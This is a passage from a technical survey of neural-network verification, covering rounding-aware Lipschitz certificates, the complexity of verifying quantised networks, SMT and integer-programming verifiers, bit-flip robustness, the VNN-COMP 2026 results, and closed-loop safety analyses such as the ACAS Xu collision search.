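The Lipschitz certificate can still work if the verifier knows how far apart the ideal and deployed networks can be. Write *f* for the difference between two scores in the ideal network, and *g* for the same difference in the deployed one. Suppose that *f* and *g* never differ by more than *D* at any input within the radius. For two such inputs *x* and *x*′, the triangle inequality gives the same kind of bound as for a verified transducer and its replacement:

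|*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)| ≤ *L* · *d*(*x*, *x*′) + 2*D*.

The deployed network's output can differ from the ideal network's by up to *D* at each of *x* and *x*′, which adds 2*D* to the bound on the output change. For transducers, this extra term could become part of *K*, but it has to stay separate for networks because their inputs can be extremely close together.

Rounding to multiples of 0.1 has no Lipschitz constant, but the bound still holds, with *L* = 1 and *D* = 0.05. For the inputs 0.0499 and 0.0501, the bound on the output difference is 0.0002 + 0.1 = 0.1002, and the actual difference is 0.1.

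The deployed network's decision is safe if its lead over every rival exceeds *L* · ε + 2*D*. In the small network, the lead was 3 points and *L* was 3.16. If rounding could change the difference between the scores by up to *D* = 0.1, the largest certifiable radius would fall from 0.95 to 0.89.

*D* has to cover the whole region, because the rounding error at *x*′ may be larger than at *x*. The verifier cannot try every *x*′, so Murray's method calculates a bound layer by layer. The network receives its input exactly, so the error starts at zero. Each layer then stretches the error it receives and adds new rounding errors of its own:

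new error bound = stretch × old error bound + new rounding error.

For example, if each of three layers stretches distances by a factor of 2 and the new errors are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004, the bound grows from 0.001 to 0.004 and then to 0.012. The stretch in this formula is slightly larger than the ideal layer's, because rounding affects the old error too. The new error grows with the size of the numbers entering the layer and with the number of terms in each sum. It is calculated for the worst possible order of addition, so the bound holds whichever order the deployed machine uses. The method also checks that no number can exceed the largest value in the format, because the error formulas fail if one does.

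Murray uses separate error bounds for the given input and for the surrounding region, and replaces 2*D* with their sum, which is a little smaller. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, but not the certifier that applies it, which is about 2,000 lines of Python.

### Searching for false certificates

Jia and Rinard had shown in 2021 that rounding can invalidate the results of exact verifiers, but according to Murray, nobody had established whether it can also invalidate Lipschitz certificates. These are usually conservative, so their margin might be enough to absorb a few rounding errors.

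Murray tested the verified certifier on three of its own networks, which classify handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. The first search looked for inputs very close to a boundary between two answers. For each network, it found 30 false certificates in each of three number formats (16, 32 and 64 bits). In every case, the certifier approved an input at some radius, but the deployed network gave a different answer for another input within that radius. Exact arithmetic confirmed each case.

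These false certificates had tiny radii. At such radii, *L* · ε can be smaller than the rounding error, so the condition for the ideal network does not allow for rounding. A false certificate at a radius far below any realistic disturbance does little practical harm, but it shows that the proof does not cover the deployed network.

A second search used the standard radii of 0.3 for digits, 0.25 for clothing and 0.141 for photographs. For every test image that the certifier approved, it looked within the radius for an image with ordinary pixel values that changed the decision. It found none for the three ordinary networks. This is reassuring, but the search can miss false certificates.

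However, the search found false certificates at the standard radii for 24 digit images, 204 clothing images and 370 photographs when it was run on versions of the networks that Murray had deliberately altered. Someone who supplies a network can therefore get a false certificate of robustness for it, even from a certifier with a correct proof. A buyer of a network from an untrusted source has more reason to demand a check that accounts for rounding than a developer who trained the network in the usual way.

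Murray's new certifier rejected every false certificate from both searches. It certified nothing at all for the altered networks at the standard radii.

### What a sound check costs

A sound verifier never certifies a false property, but it may reject inputs that are robust. Murray measured these false rejections for six networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. The six are the three image classifiers, one network that recognises particle collisions (HIGGS), and two that recognise handwritten letters and digits (EMNIST).

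| Network | Radius | Certified, rounding ignored | Certified, worst-case rounding | Certified, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Photographs | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

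The last column includes measurements that engineers can make before deployment. They run the network on the given input in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The 64-bit result is very close to the ideal one, so the gap between the two results closely approximates the 32-bit error at that input. Nobody can measure the error at every other input within the radius, but the 64-bit run also gives the actual sizes of the numbers inside the network. The verifier can use these sizes, with a margin for nearby inputs, in place of its worst-case estimates.

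Only the photograph classifier loses a large share of its certificates. The EMNIST network with 62 classes has hidden layers of the same sizes but loses only 1.16 percentage points, so the difference comes from the inputs rather than the network's size. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, which averages 29.2 for the photographs and 10.6 for the EMNIST images, and the photographs also have the smaller radius. On average, the allowance for rounding is 1.09 times *L* · ε for the photographs and 0.08 times *L* · ε for the EMNIST network.

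Wider layers also increase the loss, because each sum has more terms. When Murray widened the layers of the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 numbers, the loss rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, but with measurements it never exceeded 1.4.

The number format matters most. The sound check loses no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic but issues none in 16-bit arithmetic. For a sum of 3,072 products, the bound on the rounding error is about 0.0002 times the total size of the terms in 32-bit arithmetic, and about 3.5 times in 16-bit arithmetic. This is a serious limitation because specialised chips often use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers to save time and memory. Some chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32-bit arithmetic, and Murray suggests modelling this combination to get useful certificates.

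On a laptop, the basic version of the check takes between 2 and 8 milliseconds per input. Murray replaced most of the exact fractions in Gram iteration with 64-bit arithmetic and a bound on its rounding error. For the photograph classifier, this cut the time to compute the layers' stretches from 19 hours to about 20 seconds.

An older verifier, GPUPoly, tracks a range for each number inside the network and can add an allowance for rounding at every step. Murray compared it with the new method on the five image networks, counting images that were correctly classified and certified. In 32-bit arithmetic with measurements, the new method kept at least 98% of its ideal results for four networks and 77% for the photographs. GPUPoly kept nearly all of its results for digits, but between 1% and 70% for the others. The comparison is not exact, because GPUPoly measures distance differently and had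 to cover a smaller region around each image, which made its task easier. Murray also made it easier by counting only part of GPUPoly's rounding error.

### What the sound check leaves out

Murray's certifier covers networks in which every layer is a plain list of weighted sums followed by ReLU. The theory assumes each operation follows the usual floating-point standard, but some software departs from it. TensorFlow, for example, replaces extremely small 32-bit results with 0, which Murray handles on paper with a slightly larger error term. Chips that merge several operations into one or use their own arithmetic would need a separate analysis.

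A more direct approach is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small programs with known answers, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 weights. On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest. Most could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Manino and colleagues conclude that these tools are not ready for networks, although the tools have improved over the years.

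Another option is a quantised network, which stores and computes its numbers with a small fixed number of bits, often as 8-bit integers. Integer additions are exact unless a sum exceeds the available range, so their order no longer matters, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. The network still rounds when it converts its results back to eight bits, but a verifier can model that step exactly. The next section examines how much computation this takes.

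Like the proofs about one cycle of a program, all of these certificates leave out errors that build up over a long run. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, 2025) therefore treats rounding as a bounded disturbance in the safety proof of the whole control system, then uses that bound to choose how many bits each calculation needs.

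## How hard is it to verify a quantised neural network exactly?

Quantised networks save memory and energy by using small integers. Tesla designed its Autopilot Hardware 3.0, for example, to run 8-bit networks. An exact verifier reproduces every step that the chip performs, including the rounding. Given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds an input that violates it, but in practice it can take far too long.

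### Fixed-point numbers

A fixed-point number is an integer with an agreed scale. With *F* fractional bits, the integer *n* represents *n*/2^*F*. A signed four-bit format with two fractional bits uses the integers from −8 to 7 to represent the values from −2 to 1.75 in steps of 0.25. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of 1.2345, which is stored in this format as the integer 5, representing 1.25.

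Multiplication doubles the number of fractional bits. If numbers are stored as quarters, 1.25 × 0.75 becomes 5 × 3 = 15, counted in sixteenths. To get back to quarters, the program divides by 4 and rounds, which gives 4, or 1.0, instead of the exact 0.9375. Within a layer, the program adds up all the products before it rounds. A sum of 784 products of 8-bit numbers fits in 27 bits, and chips usually provide 32, so the sum is exact until it is rounded. The program then clips the result, replacing negative numbers with 0, as ReLU does, and numbers that are too large with the largest one it can store.

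Rounding can change whether a network meets its specification. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, use a network that computes

max(0, 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂) + max(0, *x*₁ + 4*x*₂)

and must never output less than 2.7. For the inputs 0.749 and 0.498, the exact output is 2.745. With six fractional bits and rounding down, the inputs become 47/64 and 31/64, and the output is about 2.69, which is too low. Rounding to the nearest 64th instead gives 2.75, which is acceptable. A verifier therefore needs to know the chip's rounding rule as well as its number of bits.

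### Robustness as a reachability question

A verifier checks whether a network is locally robust, meaning that no input in a given region produces an output in a forbidden set. For an image classifier, the region usually contains every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most *r* steps. The forbidden set contains the outputs in which another class scores at least as high as the class predicted for the original image.

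Other safety requirements have the same form. For a braking controller, the region could be "obstacle closer than ten metres" and the forbidden set could be "do not brake".

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) determines how hard this reachability problem is for linear and bit-level specifications. A linear specification is a list of linear inequalities, such as "score B − score A ≥ 0". A bit-level specification can also compare and combine individual bits of the inputs and outputs.

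| Network | Linear specification | Bit-level specification |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational numbers | NP-complete | not applicable |
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Quantised after delivery, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Quantised after delivery, floating-point with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Quantised after delivery, floating-point in general | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

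A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. NEXPTIME allows these proofs to be exponentially long. PSPACE limits memory to a polynomial amount but doesn't limit time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. All known algorithms for NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

### Guessing which neurons are active

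For a network with exact numbers, a short proof of "yes" can be a list of the active neurons. A ReLU neuron is active if it passes its number on and inactive if it outputs 0. Fixing the state of every neuron makes the network a linear function, so a linear program can check in polynomial time whether some input in the region matches the list and produces a forbidden output.

The small network from the previous section has *h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), and its scores are 2*h*₁ for A and *h*₂ for B. If *x*₁ ranges from 0 to 1 and *x*₂ from 0.5 to 1.5, then *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at least 0.5, so *h*₁ is always active. If *h*₂ is inactive, B scores 0 and A scores at least 1. If *h*₂ is active, B can match or exceed A's score only when *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ ≤ 0, but this sum is at least 1.5. No list of active neurons gives a counterexample, so the network chooses A for every input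 in these ranges. There are four possible lists for two neurons and 2^100 for 100 neurons.

If the network is already quantised, the proof is even simpler, because it is just the offending input, which a computer can check by running the network once. Quantisation does not make verification easier, though. Alsmann and colleagues use a known construction that turns a hard logic problem into a network whose only weights are 0, 1 and ½, which nearly every number format can represent.

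### What the PSPACE result says

The last three rows of the table describe a network with exact weights and a separately specified number of bits. Writing "1,000,000 bits" takes only seven digits, so an input can be exponentially longer than the problem description, which makes it too long to serve as a short proof that the specification fails. Alsmann and colleagues argue that for linear specifications, if a counterexample exists, a short one does too, but there is no such guarantee for bit-level specifications.

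*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020; conference version 2021) uses very long numbers to prove that verifying a quantised network against a bit-level specification is PSPACE-hard. The proof starts from logical formulas that contain "for every" and "there exists". Each bit position in a number represents one combination of values for the "for every" variables, and the specification tests all the positions at once. With 30 such variables, each number has over a billion bits.

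According to Alsmann and colleagues, many people have misread this result as showing that quantisation raises the complexity from NP to PSPACE. They point out that the theorem gives only a lower bound, so it shows that the problem is PSPACE-hard but not that it is PSPACE-complete. They attribute the increase to the theorem's use of bit-level specifications, whereas the NP result for exact networks uses linear ones. But their table shows that the problem stays in NP with bit-level specifications when the network is already quantised. The hardness proof needs both bit-level specifications and a number of bits that can be exponentially large, and an ordinary robustness check for an 8-bit chip involves neither.

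The new upper bound for fixed-point networks comes from a finite-state machine that reads the network's inputs and outputs one bit at a time and stores the carries. This does not work for floating-point numbers in general, because a computer has to shift one number to align it with the other before adding them, and the machine might have to store exponentially many bits in the meantime. Whether the general case is harder than PSPACE remains open.

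Two problems in the same complexity class can take different amounts of time in practice. An ideal ReLU has two straight pieces, while its 8-bit version is a staircase with 256 levels. Linear programming handles straight pieces well, but Henzinger and colleagues call it extremely inefficient for staircases.

### Trying every input

The simplest exact method runs the network on every possible input. Suppose a toy controller reads a distance and a closing speed as 4-bit numbers, each from 0 to 15, and brakes whenever the speed exceeds the distance. The verifier runs the controller on all 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of readings, stores the decisions and compares each one with its neighbours. If both readings can be wrong by one step, 196 of the decisions are robust. The other 60, where the speed minus the distance is −1, 0, 1 or 2, are not.

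With *n* inputs of *b* bits each, there are 2^(*nb*) cases.

| Inputs | Bits per input | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 256 |
| 2 | 8 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 8 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 784 | 8 | about 10^1888 |

At a million cases per second, checking every case in the third row would take almost 13 days. The fourth row is infeasible even if the search is restricted to a small region. If each of 784 pixels can change by one step in either direction, the region can contain as many as 3^784 images, or about 10^374.

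In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) applied enumeration to networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Such networks approximate a table of recommended manoeuvres because the table itself takes up gigabytes. Jia and Rinard added a first layer that rounds each reading to the nearest value in the table. The distance to the other aircraft then has 32 possible values, two angles have 41 each and two speeds have four each, which makes 860,672 combinations.

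The training data for the original networks was not available, so two new networks were trained from open-source tables. One processor core ran the smaller network on every combination of inputs in 0.384 seconds and the larger one in 0.866 seconds. One safety requirement covers only 60 combinations, and checking it took 0.002 seconds for either network. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal calculations, took 0.6 seconds for the small network and 171 seconds for the large one.

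ReluVal verifies a network for every real-valued input, whereas enumeration verifies a network that rounds its inputs first. But enumeration can run the deployed program itself, so floating-point errors cannot invalidate the result. It also barely depends on the network's internal workings. Jia and Rinard recommend enumeration whenever the application tolerates the rounding and the number of input combinations is manageable.

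The rounding layer does not make the controller robust, because neighbouring angles in the table are 9 degrees apart and a tiny change in a reading halfway between two of them can move the network's input by 9 degrees. A robustness check therefore has to compare the decisions for neighbouring values, as in the toy example.

### Translating the network into logic

For larger inputs, a verifier can use an SMT solver, a program that searches for a solution to a logical formula. The formula requires that the input lies in the region, every neuron follows the chip's arithmetic, and the output violates the property being checked. The solver treats each number as a row of bits and can translate each addition or multiplication into a logic circuit. Any solution it finds is a counterexample, and if it proves that none exists, the network has the property.

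*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) introduced the first complete method of this kind for networks with more than one bit. The solver's running time depended heavily on how the sums were written. Adding a neuron's 784 products one after another creates a chain of 783 additions, while adding them in pairs, then pairing the results, gives the same total in ten rounds. With this balanced layout, the solver handled every attack on a classifier of handwritten digits within 16 hours, with a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes. It ran out of time on every case above six bits when the sums were written as a chain.

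Henzinger and colleagues then simplified the formula before giving it to the solver. They removed branches that no input in the region can reach, gave each number only as many bits as it needs, and reused multiplications, for example by shifting 3*x* by one bit to get 6*x*. They tested a 6-bit digit classifier with layers of 784, 64, 32 and 10 neurons. The first 784 only hold the input, so 106 of the 890 neurons do any calculation. The table shows the share of test images for which the solver reached an answer.

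| Largest change per pixel | Earlier formula | Simplified formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from removing unreachable branches. Without this step, the solver settled 88 cases instead of 318. Leaving out either of the other two steps reduced the total by at most three.

### Integer programming and intervals

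Solving an integer linear program means finding whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 how to express a quantised network in this form. In their example, a neuron with 6-bit output computes (9*x*₁ − 20*x*₂)/16, rounds the result and clips it to the range from 0 to 63. The program has 64 yes-or-no variables for this neuron, one for each possible output, and exactly one must be "yes". If the variable for 3 is "yes", the value before rounding must be at least 2.5 and less than 3.5. A neuron with 8-bit output needs 256 such variables.

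Interval analysis can remove most of these variables in advance by calculating a range for each neuron. Suppose *x*₁ lies between 6 and 14 and *x*₂ between 0 and 6. Before rounding, the neuron's value then lies between −4.125 and 7.875. After rounding and clipping, it can only be a whole number from 0 to 8, so nine of the 64 variables remain.

Interval analysis is fast but ignores how neurons' values depend on each other. A second neuron in the same example computes (24*x*₁ + 17*x*₂)/16 and has a range from 9 to 27. If the next layer added the two neurons, interval analysis would give a maximum of 8 + 27 = 35. But the first neuron reaches 8 only when *x*₂ is 0, and the second reaches 27 only when *x*₂ is 6, so the true maximum is 29. Interval analysis alone therefore could not prove that the sum stays below 32, but the integer program could.

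In *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) made both techniques follow the rounding rules of the widely used PyTorch library. They represented each rounded value with a single whole-number variable within a half of the unrounded value, instead of using one variable per output level. In the interval analysis, they widened each range by a half at both ends to account for rounding. They wrote clipping as two ReLU operations so that existing tools for ReLU networks can handle it.

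The EQV tool first searches for a counterexample by changing the input in the direction that most weakens the decision. It then tries intervals, and uses the integer program only if both fail. The table shows its results for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 neurons each and about 670,000 weights, with a limit of 30 minutes per image.

| Largest change per pixel | Proved robust | Counterexample found | No answer |
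|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88% | 1% | 11% |
| 8 | 16% | 2% | 82% |
| 12 | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| 16 | 0% | 22% | 78% |

Intervals can settle many cases when the allowed input change is small, and the search finds many counterexamples when it is large. The hardest cases are in between, close to the largest change the network can withstand. Running 20 threads in parallel improved efficiency by less than 10%.

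### Robustness can rise and fall with the number of bits

Giacobbe and colleagues show that a proof for a 6-bit network need not cover the 8-bit version, so verifying one may not save the work of verifying the other. In part of their example, the network takes the input 1.5, halves it, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 1.5, rounding towards zero after each step.

| Fractional bits | Halve | Subtract from 1 | Multiply by 1.5 |
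|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The three-bit version happens to give the exact result. If the boundary between two answers lies between 0.25 and 0.375, the two-bit version gives a different answer from the other two. Giacobbe and colleagues use this to build a case in which the one-bit and three-bit versions are robust but the two-bit version is not, and they also build the reverse case. A proof for one version therefore doesn't reliably carry over to a version with more or fewer bits.

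These examples show what can happen but may not be typical. Zhang and colleagues found that when training accounted for rounding, using more bits could greatly improve robustness while barely changing accuracy. Huang and colleagues compared four ordinary networks with their quantised versions. The ordinary networks resisted small changes better, while the quantised ones resisted large changes better.

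### Flipped bits in stored weights

A disturbance can also change the network's weights. Chips store a signed integer's sign in its first bit, and flipping that bit in an 8-bit weight changes 85 to −43. Attackers can cause such flips with Rowhammer, which repeatedly accesses nearby rows of a memory chip until charge leaks between them.

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool that can prove that flipping a bit in a network's weights does not change its decision for any input in a region. Checking each flip separately would be slow, because a network with 50,000 8-bit weights has 400,000 possible single flips. Instead, the tool replaces a weight with a range that covers all the values it could take. For example, a flip can turn a 4-bit weight of −1 into 7, −5, −3 or −2. The range from −5 to 7 also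 contains many impossible values, so the tool can divide it into smaller ranges to tighten the result. If that still does not give a proof, the tool solves an exact mixed-integer program.

Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and weights of 4 to 8 bits against attacks that flip one to four bits. The analysis with ranges was up to 30 times faster than checking each flip separately, and the tool proved most of the networks safe from these attacks. By default, they assume that an attacker can alter only one weight, because existing attacks rarely alter more.

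The proof holds whatever causes the flip, so it covers a cosmic ray that hits a stored weight, but not one that hits the program or an intermediate result. In this work only the weights are integers. The network converts them back to floating-point numbers to calculate, so the results do not carry over directly to a chip that uses integers throughout.

### Current verifiers and benchmarks

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of a yearly competition, which ranked 13 tools on 3,618 questions about 553 networks. α,β-CROWN came first, Vibecheck second and PyRAT third. α,β-CROWN calculates linear bounds on the outputs and, if they are too loose, splits the problem into cases, such as a neuron being active or inactive. It therefore searches the same lists of active neurons as the NP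 argument, but the bounds let it discard many of them at once.

The table shows the range of network sizes.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Traffic signs, binarised | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| VGGNet-16 photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 |

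A network's size doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify, because some of the questions about VGGNet-16, a large network, allow only one pixel to change. Most of these networks compute with floating-point numbers. The exceptions are the traffic-sign networks, which restrict most or all of their weights to −1 and 1. The competition's overview lists no networks that compute with 8-bit integers, so its rankings provide little evidence of how well the tools would verify networks running on the chips in cars and phones.

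Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Its second place shows that AI can now produce a competitive verifier quickly, but a high rank does not prove that a verifier is sound. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. But when tools disagree, the organisers count a property as violated only if a tool supplies a valid counterexample, so a false proof is not penalised if no other tool finds one.

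The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed a small numerical tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property and another could be credited with a counterexample to it. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers ran the network on it with fixed software. If the output missed the forbidden set by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still got its points, but the result did not count against tools that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary can still pass on one system and fail on another, because the networks round their results.

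Checking *K*-robustness involves two runs of the same network because the property compares every pair of inputs. Local robustness needs only one run because the original input is fixed. A new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can describe both runs in one query. The older format could not do this directly, so benchmark designers sometimes had to build parts of the specification into the network.

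## What can be guaranteed when a neural network controls a machine?

A certificate of local robustness covers a single decision, but a controller makes a new decision at every tick. Each command moves the machine, which changes the next reading, an arrangement called a closed loop. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2024) points out that errors compound through this feedback, so a proof has to cover the network and the machine together.

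A perfectly robust controller can still fail to keep a machine near its target. Suppose the machine's deviation from its target grows by 10% per tick unless a command corrects it. A network that outputs 0 for every reading is as robust as possible because its output never changes, but it lets a deviation of 0.01 grow past 1 in 49 ticks.

A network can make sensible individual decisions and still fail to keep a machine safe. Researchers often check that an aircraft collision-avoidance network commands a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, note that this check does not prove that the two aircraft will miss each other. Whether they do also depends on how the aircraft responds and on what the network commands in the following seconds.

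### A bound on the error in the loop

Consider a plant with a single state variable,

*x*′ = *ax* + *bu*,

where *x* is the current state, *u* the command and *x*′ the next state. Now compare two runs. In the ideal run, the sensor is exact and the controller has Lipschitz constant *L* and unlimited precision. In the real run, the sensor can be wrong by up to *s*, and rounding can change the network's command by up to *D*.

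If the two states are *e* apart, the real controller's reading is at most *e* + *s* from the ideal state. The two commands therefore differ by at most *L*(*e* + *s*) + *D*. The plant multiplies this difference by |*b*| and the old error by |*a*|, so

*e*′ ≤ (|*a*| + |*b*|*L*) · *e* + |*b*|(*Ls* + *D*).

With *a* = 0.5, *b* = 1, *L* = 0.3, *s* = 0.01 and *D* = 0.001, each tick keeps at most 80% of the old error and adds at most 0.004. The error settles at or below 0.02, because 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.004 = 0.02. If *L* is 0.6 instead, the factor of 0.8 becomes 1.1, so the bound grows by 10% each tick, plus the new errors.

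| Bound on the error, starting from 0 | 1 tick | 10 ticks | 50 ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 0.3 | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| *L* = 0.6 | 0.007 | 0.112 | 8.1 |

A loop can be stable even when its bound grows. The controllers *u* = −0.6*x* and *u* = 0.6*x* both have *L* = 0.6. The first gives *x*′ = −0.1*x*, so *x* returns to 0 quickly and the error settles at or below 0.008. The second gives *x*′ = 1.1*x*, so *x* grows without limit. *L* measures how strongly the controller reacts but not in which direction, so the bound must cover the worse case.

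The same reasoning applies when a network replaces another controller. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) bounds the gap, in continuous time, between the system's run under the original controller and its run under the network. The bound depends on the network's approximation error. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) covers predictive controllers, which plan a sequence of commands at every tick and carry out the first. The designer makes the predictive controller tolerate command errors up to some limit, then proves that the network's commands differ from the controller's by no more than that limit. The original guarantees of safety and stability then also hold for the network, although they become probabilistic when the disturbances are random.

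### Forward reachability

Forward reachability tracks a set of states instead of comparing two runs. A tool starts with every state the machine might be in. At each tick, it computes a set containing every command the network could output, then a set containing every possible next state. If none of these sets of states overlaps a forbidden region, the machine is safe for all the ticks computed.

The sets must have simple shapes, such as boxes, so they usually contain states that the machine cannot reach. This excess can grow from tick to tick. Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1 in the loop with *u* = −0.6*x*. A tool that uses plain intervals computes that 0.5*x* lies within ±0.5 and the command within ±0.6, so it bounds the next state by ±1.1. The true range is ±0.1, because both terms depend on the same *x*. After ten ticks, the computed range is ±2.6 and the true one is less than a billionth.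 Better tools track some of these dependencies.

Unrolling the loop this way covers only a limited time. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that a finite model of the system's behaviour can cover unlimited time. It also cites a study in which image-based controllers that updated more often had smaller regions of guaranteed safety.

Another way to cover unlimited time is to find a forward-invariant set, which the state never leaves once it is inside. In the first example above, the errors of at most 0.02 form such a set. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) looks for invariant sets for controllers that engineers train on a simulated plant, because training on a real one could damage it or take too long. Because the simulation moves in steps and the real plant also moves between them, the method enlarges the invariant set by a margin and checks that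 the enlarged set contains no forbidden state.

### Searching backwards from a collision

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. For an early prototype, researchers compressed its table of manoeuvres by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. Once a second, the system selects a network according to its previous command and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The network then chooses between flying on and turning left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

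Bak and Tran set out to prove that this loop avoids collisions. They rounded the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the networks, so that a verifier could simply run the networks on each combination, as in Jia and Rinard's enumeration. To avoid following every possible encounter from its beginning, they searched backwards:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small cells. A collision here means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation.
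2. For each cell and each possible last command, calculate the states one second earlier from which that command leads into the cell.
3. Run the networks on every grid point among those states, and keep only the parts where they give that command.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, the collision cannot happen. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart in one of them, which is beyond the system's range, the search has found a complete path to a collision.

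The analysis assumes perfect sensors, aircraft that obey commands instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions favour the system, so sensor noise or a slow pilot cannot explain any collision the analysis finds.

The first attempt divided the collisions into 1,267,200 cells and usually found a path to one of these cells in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed such encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the two aircraft still collided. In one case, an aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the system turned it back into that path.

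Another collision appears to come from the kind of jump that a robustness check is meant to detect. The networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. When the intruder crossed the line directly behind the aircraft, this number jumped from one end of the range to the other, although the real direction had barely changed. A few seconds before the collision, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran consider the jump a strong candidate for the cause. A certificate for small changes in the angle would not cover it, because the network's input changes by almost 360 degrees.

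The search could prove safety only under restricted conditions. With the aircraft's speed fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, it proved all 38,400 cells safe in about a minute. With the aircraft's speed anywhere between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, it checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. Both proofs apply to the system with rounded inputs, not to the original. At 964 feet per second, just below the range covered by the second proof, the original networks allowed a collision.

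Random simulation finds some of these failures but misses the extreme ones. It found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and 0.07 when the vertical separation was shrinking. Over 150 million same-altitude simulations, the fastest aircraft to collide was flying at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

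If the search finds a collision only in the rounded system, the verifier can make the grid finer and try again. Bak and Tran prove that repeating this eventually gives either a safe rounded system or a real collision in the original. In practice, a real collision is easier to reach, because the search can refine only the cells that look unsafe. The failures were found in an early prototype under idealised conditions, so aircraft in service may not have the same flaws. Still, checks of single decisions had missed these serious failures in some of the most widely studied networks in the field.

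### When the estimated state is wrong

Many controllers rely on a position estimate from a camera or another imperfect source. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes that the error in this estimate always takes the worst value within fixed limits. For each state on a grid, the method works backwards in time to calculate how close the machine could come to failure before a deadline. The states from which failure is possible form the unsafe region.

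The method can find the worst error exactly if the controller is a simple formula. For a neural network, α,β-CROWN calculates a range of commands for all the estimates within the error limits. The method then assumes the worst command in that range, which is safe but can make the calculated unsafe region too large.

Lin and colleagues first study an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, which must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a short formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The system has three state variables, and each calculation for a 20-second run took at most two seconds on a graphics processor. The aircraft stays on the runway from its starting position if the network's errors stay within limits that contain 99.68% of the errors measured on simulated images. If the limits are widened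 to contain 99.7%, the controller is no longer safe, but the same formula is safe with other settings.

This guarantee depends on measurements, because nobody has proved how wrong the camera network can be. About one test error in 300 lies outside the verified limits, and real images could produce larger errors than simulated images do.

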